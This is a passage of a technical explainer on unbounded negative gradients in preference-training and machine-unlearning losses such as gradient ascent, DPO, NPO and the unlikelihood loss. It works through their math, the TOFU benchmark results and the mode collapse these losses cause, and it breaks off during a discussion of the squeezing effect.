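# Unbounded negative gradients in preference and unlearning losses, and how they are stabilised

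## What is a negative gradient, and which training losses contain one?

A negative gradient is the part of a training update that lowers the probability a language model gives to a particular text. In most language-model training, developers supply text and each update makes that text more likely. Two later kinds of training also use examples of what a model should not write. In preference training, developers supply pairs of answers to the same prompt and make the worse answer less likely. In machine unlearning, they take a model that has memorised something, such as a private person's details or a copyrighted book, and make that text less likely, hoping the model will then behave as if it had never been trained on it.

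The simplest loss of this kind has no minimum because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. A model trained on it for too long tends to collapse into repeated words. Researchers have proposed many remedies, most of them small changes to the loss function.

### From logits to a training loss

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax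 turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since the probabilities must add up to one, none can change alone. If the logit of "all" drops from 1.2 to 0.2, its probability falls to 0.23 and the other three rise to 0.46, 0.20 and 0.11.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With x for the prompt, y for the response and π_θ for a model with parameters θ:

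log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

This sum is the response's log-likelihood. Computers handle it better than the product because, as Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs*, a product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small to represent. For example, an ordinary response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and a log-likelihood of about −69.

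In ordinary training the loss at each position is the cross-entropy, which here reduces to minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "all", the loss is 0.82; if it was "that", the loss is 2.5. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

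θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over many batches of text.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to prompts with good responses attached. Only the response tokens count towards the loss. If y_w is the good response and E means the average over the dataset, then

L_SFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y_w|x)]

The supervised fine-tuning loss has no negative gradient. It does make some text less likely, because raising one response's probability takes probability away from others, as the four-word example shows, but it does not single out which text. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, reserve the term "negative gradient" for methods that explicitly make certain responses less likely by multiplying the gradient of their likelihood by a negative coefficient.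 By that definition, one can tell whether a loss has a negative gradient from the signs in its update, without running any training.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The chosen response is a refusal, and the rejected response starts explaining how to fake expense reports. The usual way to collect such pairs is to sample two answers from a model after supervised fine-tuning and have people mark the one they prefer.

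Developers long used these pairs in two stages. They first fitted a reward model to the pairs, a network that gives each response a score r(x,y), and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average score. A penalty kept the language model close to the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy from before this second stage. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

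Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do both stages with one loss. They started from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution,

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model is thus the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Solving for the reward gives

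r(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the standard model of human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards. It sets the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l at σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both responses share the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

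L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β · m)], with

m = log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

Each of the two terms in m is a log-ratio, which measures how far the log-likelihood of a response has moved since training began. The margin m is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. At the first step, the trained model is usually identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.69. If training then raises the chosen response's log-likelihood by 2 and lowers the rejected response's by 5, the margin is 7, and with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.7), or about 0.40.

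The log-likelihood of the rejected response y_l enters the DPO margin with a minus sign. A gradient step on the DPO loss therefore adds a multiple of ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) to the parameters and subtracts the same multiple of ∇log π_θ(y_l|x). The subtracted term is the negative gradient. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) divides the loss the same way, into parts for positive and negative learning.

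### Forget sets and gradient ascent

In unlearning, there is often no better answer to pair with the unwanted one. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) considers a model trained on a dataset of prompts and responses, which is split into a forget set that the model must unlearn and a retain set containing the rest. The ideal result, which Zhang and colleagues call the retrained model, is the model the developer would have got by training only on the retain set. Retraining a large model from scratch usually costs too much, so researchers look for a cheaper update that brings the existing model close to the retrained one.

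Gradient ascent (GA) is the most direct attempt. It takes the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set and maximises it:

L_GA(θ) = E[log π_θ(y|x)], averaged over the forget set

Despite its name, gradient ascent is implemented by minimising a loss, L_GA, which is the negative of the prediction loss. L_GA has the opposite sign to L_SFT and uses different data, so its entire gradient is a negative gradient. The rationale is that gradient descent put the information into the model, so reversing the descent should roughly remove it.

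Many methods add terms to L_GA. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests a version called gradient difference, which adds the ordinary loss on the retain set so that the model keeps what it should know. Another version adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Developers can also avoid a negative gradient by replacing each answer in the forget set with something like "I do not know the answer" and running supervised fine-tuning on the result.

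### Why fixed data matters

Preference training with reinforcement learning also has a negative gradient. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, samples responses from the current model, scores them with a reward model and rescales the scores around zero, so below-average responses get a negative coefficient. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) works similarly but can use each sample for several updates. Tajwar and colleagues classify preference methods by whether they sample from the current model and whether they have a negative gradient. Unlearning losses fit the same scheme.

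| Training method | Source of the responses | Negative gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | fixed dataset | no |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own best-scoring samples | current model | no |
| REINFORCE, PPO | current model | yes |
| DPO and its close variants | fixed dataset | yes |
| Gradient ascent | fixed forget set | yes |
| Fine-tuning on "I do not know" answers | fixed dataset | no |

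Most of the losses that cause concern in this field combine a negative gradient with offline data, meaning responses fixed in advance. Suppose a model gives a short rejected answer a probability of one in a million. A method that samples from the model will draw that answer about once in a million samples, so in practice it stops pushing the answer down. PPO, which reuses its samples, also filters out responses whose probability has moved too far since they were drawn. With offline data, the same answer comes back on every pass through the dataset, however unlikely it has become, and training keeps lowering its probability unless something in the loss makes the gradient shrink. Zhang and colleagues point out that in gradient ascent the gradient does not shrink, even on an example the model has already unlearned. Sampling cannot easily replace the forget set either, because the task is to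 remove a specific body of text.

Offline preference data can also contain rejected responses that were unlikely from the start. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling pairs from the reference model, but they note that people would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from another model. In that case, they suggest first training the reference model on the chosen responses to narrow the mismatch. Later practice has moved further from the original recipe. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes pairs in which a strong model writes the chosen response and a much weaker one writes the rejected response, such as the 32-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and reports that the open model Olmo 3 used this approach. He also lists SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, also from the second half of 2025, among models trained with DPO or a mixture containing it. He thinks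 DPO produces a solid model but not the best one.

### The TOFU benchmark

Much of the evidence on unlearning losses comes from one benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU) by Maini and colleagues, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the de facto testbed for language models. It contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote them from attributes the researchers fixed beforehand, such as birthplace, year of birth and genre. In an early trial without fixed attributes, GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and repeatedly used the words "echoes", "tides" and "whispers" in book titles.

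The experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). Because the authors do not exist, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. The experimenter can therefore produce the ideal result with little compute, by fine-tuning a second copy of the base model on the retain set only, and compare the unlearned model with it.

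Forget quality measures how close the unlearned model comes to that second copy. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio: the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer, with each probability adjusted for length. If an invented novelist writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might name romance instead. The ratio is low when the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, even if it no longer reproduces the original sentence. Each model has its own distribution of truth ratios over the forget set, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The test's p-value is the forget quality.

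A higher p-value is better here. A model that has trained on all the authors and unlearned nothing gets about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% task. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, which is the usual threshold. It is fairly lenient, since failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none, and the test detects less with the 40 questions of the 1% task than with the hundreds in the larger ones. An unlearned model should resemble one that never trained on these authors, so it can fail either by retaining the answers or by giving them probabilities far from those that such a model would give.

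Model utility measures performance on what the model should keep. It uses three scores: the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a rescaled truth ratio. Each is computed on questions about the retained invented authors, real authors, and world facts. Maini and colleagues combine the nine resulting scores with a harmonic mean so that one very low score substantially lowers the result. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.01, the harmonic mean is 0.08, while an ordinary average would be 0.71.

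## Why does lowering a likelihood have no floor, and what exactly is unbounded?

Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training text. This loss has a minimum of 0, at p = 1. Gradient ascent minimises log p, which has no minimum. Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers that loss by 2.3, and so does cutting p from one in a billion to one in ten billion, even though the model would already almost never output the text.

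Papers on unlearning often describe the consequence as an exploding gradient. This is true of the gradient with respect to the token's probability, but the gradient with respect to its logit never exceeds 1. The gradient with respect to the network's weights can grow, but only under further conditions.

### The gradient of log p for one token

Take a single unwanted token y with probability p, and let the loss be log p. Its derivative with respect to p is

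d(log p)/dp = 1/p

which is 2 at p = 0.5 and a million at p = 0.000001. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024), which deals with removing one participant's data from a jointly trained model, gives this explosion as the reason why gradient ascent is unstable. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) calls the factor 1/p the "inverse confidence" term and holds it mainly responsible for excessive unlearning, because it directs more attention to tokens that the model has already unlearned.

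Training does not adjust p directly, however. It adjusts the weights, which affect p only through the logits. With z_k for the logit of token k, the softmax formula gives

log p = z_y − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

and differentiating gives

∂(log p)/∂z_y = 1 − p

∂(log p)/∂z_j = −p_j for every other token j

The factor 1/p has disappeared because an unlikely token's probability hardly responds to its logit. The derivative dp/dz_y = p(1 − p) is tiny when p is tiny, and multiplying it by 1/p leaves 1 − p. A token that the model has already unlearned therefore gets nearly full weight at every step, but the weight does not keep growing. This is a serious fault in a loss, though a milder one than the term "inverse confidence" suggests.

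If the logits were free parameters, one step of gradient descent on log p would lower z_y by η(1 − p) and raise each other logit by ηp_j. Supervised fine-tuning reverses the signs, so it raises z_y by η(1 − p), which shrinks as the model learns and p moves towards 1. Gradient descent on log p moves p towards 0, so each step lowers z_y by an amount that grows towards its maximum, η, and stays there.

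This also makes gradient ascent slow to start. A model that has memorised a text may give the next token a probability of 0.999, and the gradient on that token's logit then has a magnitude of only 0.001. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) notes that it is hard to leave this starting point without an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales small gradients. Once the token is unlikely and there is little left to unlearn, the gradient is about a thousand times larger. The gradients add up over the tokens in a response, so 100 unlearned tokens each contribute a gradient with a magnitude close to the maximum of 1, unless the loss divides by length.

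Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a linear classifier, which computes each class's logit by multiplying the input vector x by that class's weight vector. Once the classifier has unlearned an example, the gradient with respect to the unwanted class's weight vector is approximately x, so every further step can move the output by the same amount.

### How a bounded push can produce growing weights

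In a network deeper than a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to a weight also depends on the other weights and on the activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), both of which change during training. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient ascent in a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers without attention. The perceptron's last layer multiplies a vector of activations a by a weight matrix W to produce the logits, z = Wa.

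They begin with the loss. The prediction loss on the unwanted token can be written as

−log p = log(1 + Σ_(j≠y) exp(z_j − z_y))

If m is the largest of the gaps z_j − z_y and there are C possible tokens, this loss lies between m and log(1 + C·exp(m)). The loss can therefore go to infinity only if m does, which requires at least one logit to grow without limit in magnitude.

The logits z, weight matrix W and activations a satisfy ‖z‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖a‖, where double bars denote the norm. If the logits go to infinity while the activations stay bounded, W must therefore grow without limit. If the activations do not stay bounded, the gradient with respect to W becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because its norm equals the norm of the logit gradient times ‖a‖, and the logit gradient does not vanish under gradient ascent.

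The theorem thus gives growing weights or growing gradients in the last layer, and not necessarily both. With bounded activations, the gradient of the last layer stays bounded too, because the norm of the logit gradient can never exceed √2. To show that gradients grow in earlier layers, Garg and colleagues prove a further theorem. Backpropagation sends the error signal from the logits to the earlier layers through the transpose of W, so a large W magnifies the signal. The proof assumes four things:

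- the prediction loss on the unwanted text goes to infinity;
- the activations entering the last layer stay bounded;
- the logit gradient always keeps a fixed share of its length in the direction that the transpose of W stretches most;
- the layers in between never reduce the signal to zero.

The last of these assumptions is too weak for the proof, although Garg and colleagues consider them all standard and reasonable. It requires the smallest singular value of the intermediate layers, meaning the smallest factor by which those layers can scale a vector, to be above zero at every step. But this factor could still shrink as fast as W grows, and the signal would then stay the same size. The proof needs a fixed positive lower limit on this factor, and another on the activations that enter the earlier layer. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can violate even the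 stated assumption, since one switched-off unit in the layer before the output reduces the factor to zero. The theorem describes a plausible way for gradients to grow, but it does not prove that they must grow in every network.

Its first assumption can also fail in a transformer. Most language models normalise the final activations, and developers often train them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to some layers and freezes the original weights. If the output matrix and the scale of the normalisation are frozen, ‖W‖ and ‖a‖ both have upper limits, and so do the logits. This gives log p a floor, which comes from the architecture rather than the loss. The loss still pushes log p towards that floor at full strength, and the model may become unusable before log p reaches it.

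Gradients do become large in practice. Garg and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) for 1,000 iterations to forget 10% of TOFU, using LoRA and gradient difference. The gradient norm in the feedforward layers climbed to about 100,000. When they used a sine function to bound the adapters' values, the norm stayed between 10 and 100. Weights and gradients grew much faster in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers.

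Gradient difference includes the ordinary loss on the retain set, so this experiment also shows that a retain loss does not reliably prevent the growth. The retain loss cannot go below 0, but its sum with log p has no floor and can keep falling if the model can lower the probability of the forget set without raising the retain loss much. The retain loss helps only where the two objectives conflict, because its gradient then pushes the shared weights in the opposite direction.

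Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, report a similar failure for gradient ascent. They tracked the correct token's log-probability minus that of its strongest competitor. Under gradient ascent this difference fell towards minus infinity, and the model's general performance collapsed within tens of steps.

### The unlikelihood loss

A loss can lower a token's probability without using log p. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted language models to repeat themselves less. When their conventionally trained model always picked the most likely next token, on average 43% of the word sequences that they counted in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They kept the ordinary loss on the correct token and added a penalty for tokens that had already appeared in the context:

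L_UL = −log(1 − p)

This is the unlikelihood loss. It is the ordinary prediction loss for the event that the model does not produce the unwanted token. The event has probability 1 − p, so the loss has a floor of 0, which it approaches as p falls to 0. Its derivative with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and multiplying by p(1 − p) gives the derivative with respect to the token's logit:

∂L_UL/∂z_y = p

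The push on an unwanted token's logit is proportional to the token's remaining probability, p. *DisCup* (2022), a paper on steering generated text, combines the unlikelihood loss on an unwanted token with the ordinary loss on a wanted one and derives a push of 2p on the unwanted token's logit. One p comes from the unlikelihood loss and the other from the ordinary loss, which lowers every logit except the wanted token's.

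| p | log p | its gradient in p | its gradient in the logit | −log(1 − p) | its gradient in p | its gradient in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 1.000001 | 0.000001 |

The losses log p and −log(1 − p) have equal gradients at p = 0.5, but at p = 10⁻⁶ the gradient of log p is about a million times larger.

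Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, the unwanted one starts at p = 0.5, and a push at full strength widens the gap between their logits by 1. Gradient ascent then takes 6 steps to bring p below 0.01 and 16 to bring it below one in a million. The unlikelihood loss takes about 100 steps to reach 0.01 and about a million to reach one in a million. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered log p to about −1,000 and is still lowering it by 1 per step, while the unlikelihood loss has brought p to about 0.001 and now barely moves it. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result, in which drift is linear under gradient ascent and logarithmic under their own loss.

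The unlikelihood loss and its derivative with respect to p both go to infinity as p approaches 1. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, conclude that the upward push on the wanted token can also grow without bound. Their formula for that push contains the term p · p_j/(1 − p), where p_j is the wanted token's probability in the same context. But p and p_j come from the same distribution, so their sum is at most 1. This means p_j/(1 − p) is at most 1, and the term never exceeds p. As with gradient ascent, the gradient with respect to the logits is bounded.

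Other bounded losses follow the same pattern. The simplest is p itself, whose logit gradient is p(1 − p). Tuan and Wang analyse ExMATE, which minimises the average per-token probability of the unwanted response. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* replaces gradient ascent with −log(1 − p/2), whose logit gradient is p(1 − p)/(2 − p). Both gradients fall to zero at p = 1 as well as at p = 0, so both losses start slowly on text that the model has memorised, where the original unlikelihood loss has its largest logit gradient.

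In the DPO paper, the "unlikelihood" baseline uses a different loss from the −log(1 − p) of Welleck and colleagues, although Rafailov and colleagues credit it to them. The baseline raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and directly lowers that of the rejected one, so it minimises log p for the rejected response, which has no floor. Rafailov and colleagues omitted it from their summarisation and dialogue experiments because it produced mostly meaningless responses, which they attributed to unconstrained likelihood minimisation. That failure is evidence against minimising log p, but not against minimising −log(1 − p).

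### Three tests for a loss that lowers probabilities

These examples suggest three questions to ask of any loss with a negative gradient.

1. **Floor:** is the loss bounded below?
2. **Fading:** does its gradient with respect to the unwanted token's logit go to zero as p goes to zero?
3. **Stopping point:** is there a set of finite logits at which the loss stops pushing altogether?

A floor on the loss and a fading gradient usually occur together, but they are separate properties. For example, the loss −log(1 − log p) has a logit gradient of (1 − p)/(1 − log p), which fades to 0.07 at p = 0.000001, yet the loss still goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0, so the model's logits would drift more and more slowly without ever settling.

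Yin and colleagues formalise the fading test. They call a loss token-saturating if, for every token of the unwanted answer, the size of the logit gradient stays below some function of that token's probability p that goes to zero as p does. For the unlikelihood loss, this function can be p itself. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is essentially the DPO loss without the chosen response, satisfies the definition with a function proportional to p^β, at least under the conditions that Yin and colleagues observed at every checkpoint they examined.

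A loss that passes the fading test can still have a gradient that fades slowly. In NPO with β = 0.1, the factor that multiplies a response's gradient is still about 40% of its starting value when the response has dropped to a millionth of its original probability. DPO gives the same figure if the chosen response's probability has not changed. The DPO gradient fades as the margin grows, not with the rejected response's probability alone. If both responses become less likely together, the margin does not grow and the gradient keeps pushing the rejected response's probability down.

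DPO, NPO and the unlikelihood loss have no stopping point. Each keeps pushing down the probability of the unwanted text, more and more weakly, because the loss is lowest when that probability is exactly 0 (or, in DPO, when the margin is infinite), which no finite logits can produce. Supervised fine-tuning also has no stopping point when every prompt has a single correct response, since no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1. But when the training data contain different continuations of the same text, their gradients balance. If "all" follows a phrase in three cases out of four, training stops changing the probability of "all" once it reaches 0.75.

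An unlearning loss can use the same principle. If the loss is the cross-entropy to a fixed target distribution q, the gradient with respect to each token's logit is the token's current probability minus its target. With a target of 0.01 for the unwanted token, the gradient is 0.49 at p = 0.5, which lowers the logit, and zero at p = 0.01. At p = 0.000001 it is about −0.01, which raises the logit. UNDIAL is a loss of this kind. It trains the model towards a flattened version of a teacher model's predictions. Yin and colleagues point out that it is not token-saturating, because its gradient does not vanish as p goes to zero. Such a loss can therefore fail the fading test even though it has a stopping point, but the failure does no harm here because the gradient below the target moves the probability back towards it.

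A loss can also switch itself off. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, raise the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set, meaning that they spread probability more evenly over the vocabulary. Their loss at each position is

max(0, τ log V − H)

where H is the entropy, V the size of the vocabulary and τ a fraction between 0 and 1. The highest possible entropy is log V, which is about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With τ = 0.5, the gradient would be exactly zero at any position where the entropy had reached 5.2. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues make this their main objection to earlier methods: gradient ascent diverges, and NPO damps its gradient without ever bringing it to zero.

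| Loss | Floor? | Fading? | Stopping point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, log p | no | no | no |
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | yes | yes | no |
| DPO | yes | yes, if the chosen response holds its probability | no |
| NPO | yes | yes, slowly when β is small | no |
| Cross-entropy to a fixed target with no zeros | yes | no, it reverses below the target | yes |
| Entropy up to a threshold | yes | depends on the entropy and not on p | yes |

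The tests concern only the shape of the loss, so they don't show whether the trained model is good. A loss's stopping point can be in the wrong place, for example if its target gives the unwanted token more probability than a retrained model would. Training on a loss with no stopping point can still produce a good model if the developer ends training in time.

### Why gradient-norm clipping does not solve the problem

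Most training code already contains a safeguard against exploding gradients. Gradient-norm clipping compares the norm of the whole gradient g with a threshold c and shortens the gradient if it is too long:

g ← g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

Clipping the gradient's norm to at most c leaves its direction unchanged. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step is then at most ηc long, so a single extreme batch cannot wreck the model. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* uses clipping for this purpose and notes that it is equivalent to lowering the learning rate.

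A lower learning rate slows gradient ascent but does not stop it. In the two-token example, if every step is halved, p falls below one in a million after about 30 steps instead of 16, and it keeps falling. Clipped training can move the weights by up to ηcT in T steps. Ordinary training rarely moves them that far, because its gradients shrink or change direction as the model approaches a minimum. Under gradient ascent, the push on the logits keeps its sign on every pass through the forget set, so the small steps tend to add up. Clipping does not change the loss function, so a loss that fails the three tests still fails them.

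Clipping can also weaken the effect of the retain loss. Suppose the ascent term's gradient has norm 100,000, the retain term's gradient has norm 10, and the code clips their sum to norm 1. The retain term then contributes only about 0.0001 to the clipped gradient, and almost all of the update goes into making the forget set less likely.

*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies the kind of model used to generate images, avoids this by scaling only the ascent term, setting its norm at each step to about 10% of the retain gradient's norm. If g is the retain gradient and v the scaled ascent term, a small step of size t along −(g + v) changes the retain loss by approximately −t(‖g‖² + g·v). Even if v points directly against g, the change is about −0.9t‖g‖², so the retain loss still falls. This holds only for small enough steps, and anything the retain loss doesn't measure can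 still get worse. According to the paper, theory does not guarantee that the scaled ascent term will achieve unlearning.

AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which Zhang and colleagues remark makes it insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If nearly every gradient exceeds the clipping threshold, lowering the threshold shrinks them all by the same factor, and AdamW largely cancels the change, so clipping is no longer equivalent to lowering the learning rate. When the gradients of a bounded loss shrink slowly and there is no retain loss, the same rescaling can partly offset the shrinkage. How soon a loss stops changing the model therefore depends on the optimiser and the other terms in the objective as well as on its own gradient.

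## Why does a model trained this way end up producing gibberish?

A loss that lowers the probability of a text does not specify what the model should write instead. When a training step lowers the probability of one token, the softmax raises the probability of the most likely of the remaining tokens and can lower all the others. After enough steps, the model puts almost all its probability on a few tokens, whether or not they make sense. Experiments show this collapse clearly, and the algebra for a single token is simple, but it is less certain how the collapse leads the model to repeat one word a hundred times.

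### What collapsed models write

The DPO paper shows two samples from a model that collapsed when trained with the paper's "unlikelihood" baseline, which has no reference model or sigmoid to limit it. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a man complains that the woman he is seeing has not answered his messages, and the model's summary is the word "girl" followed by "when" about a hundred times. The other post is about accidentally kicking an old woman at a funeral. Its summary begins "when an old woman was tripping the" and then repeats "when" to the end.

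The researchers sampled at temperature 1, so they drew each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. This rules out the kind of loop that even a healthy model can fall into when the most likely next token is always chosen. If "when" had a probability of 0.95 at each position, a run of 100 would occur 0.6% of the time. At 0.99, it would occur 37% of the time. The model had therefore become almost certain of one word at nearly every position.

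The researchers still used this baseline on an easier task, continuing the opening words of film reviews with positive sentiment, so a loss that ruins a model on one task can be usable on another.

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked versions of Llama 2 which book by an invented TOFU author most clearly reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The original model named the correct book. A model retrained without that author made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". A collapsed model answered "keen keen keen keen".

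### How quickly the collapse comes

Zhang and colleagues tracked gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, averaging over five random seeds. On the 1% task, they tested the model after every gradient step. Forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. The forget set has 40 questions and each batch has 32 examples, so six steps are at most five passes over the data. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality rose at first without reaching the usual threshold of 0.05, then dropped to a tiny fraction of its peak.

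Forget quality measures resemblance to a retrained model, so it also falls when unlearning goes too far. Other measurements from the 5% task confirm that the model was breaking down. Model utility fell quickly to zero, and the model's predictions on questions about the real world moved far from the original model's. The unlearned model then began to produce gibberish.

Adding a retain loss did not prevent the decline in forget quality. On the 1% task, forget quality under gradient difference peaked at the sixth step and then declined, as it did under plain gradient ascent. Developers who use these methods therefore often stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in the best stopping time. Developers also can't use forget quality to decide when to stop, since computing it requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to make unnecessary.

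Yin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had already gone through another unlearning method. Within about ten steps, each on a single example, the prediction loss on the retain set rose into the hundreds. If this figure is an average per token, as is usual, the model was doing much worse than guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would give a loss of only about 11.8. A loss in the hundreds requires the model to confidently predict wrong tokens, leaving almost no probability for the correct ones.

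Lu and colleagues measured the damage in generated answers using ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. They tested on TOFU and on a dataset of scientific abstracts, from which the model had to forget one field of research. Gradient ascent and gradient difference each ran for one pass over 400 examples from the forget set. The scores below are averages over three runs.

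| Model and data | Questions or texts from | Original | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TOFU | forget set | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, TOFU | retain set | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, TOFU | forget set | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, TOFU | retain set | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2-7B, abstracts | forget set | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
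| Llama-2-7B, abstracts | retain set | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, abstracts | forget set | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, abstracts | retain set | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

A retrained model still scores 0.38 on TOFU's forget set because a fluent wrong answer reuses many words from the question. Gradient ascent's score of zero therefore indicates damage rather than more thorough forgetting. The retain set scores also indicate damage, since after one pass neither unlearned model could reproduce any part of the answers it was supposed to keep.

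On the abstracts, gradient ascent did less damage, but its results varied more. Across the three Qwen3 runs, the retain score averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.33. One collapsed run scoring zero and two runs scoring about 0.69 would give almost exactly these figures. A developer who tried the method once might therefore get either a damaged but working model or a ruined one.

Gradient difference did better on average, but small changes to the data could make it fail too. In another TOFU experiment, Lu and colleagues added 400 paraphrases from the forget set to the retain set. With Llama 2, gradient difference's score on separate test questions fell from 0.76 in the original experiment to 0.07. Their method, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a classifier cannot trace to the forget set, produced a lower percentage of incoherent answers.

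### Why the loss does not rule out nonsense

The gradient ascent loss depends only on the probability of the unwanted text. Suppose that text is the correct answer to the question about the radiologist's son, and two models each give it a probability of one in a billion. Both have the same loss, even if one answers with an invented title and the other with "keen keen keen keen". They would also have the same loss under Zhang and colleagues' bounded loss, or any other loss that depends only on this probability.

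Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem by scoring the three answers with the original model. The correct answer has a log-likelihood of −0.007, the invented title −1.00 and the repeated "keen" −1.50, so the gibberish is the least likely of the three. The comparison is indirect, because gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer under the model being trained and does not search for answers that are unlikely under the original model.

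They also point out that the right likelihood to aim for differs from answer to answer. A model retrained without the forgotten data gives some of the forgotten answers a fairly high probability, because it can guess them from the question or from what it learned elsewhere, and gives others a very low one. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every answer past these levels without slowing down, which would explain why forget quality rises before it falls.

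This explains why the loss permits gibberish, but to see why training produces it, we need to track where the probability removed from the unwanted token goes.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this in a simplified model. A fixed network turns the context into a vector of features φ, and training changes only the output weights that turn φ into logits. If y is the unwanted token, one step of gradient ascent on its prediction loss changes the logits as follows:

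z_y ← z_y − s(1 − p_y)

z_i ← z_i + s·p_i for every other token i

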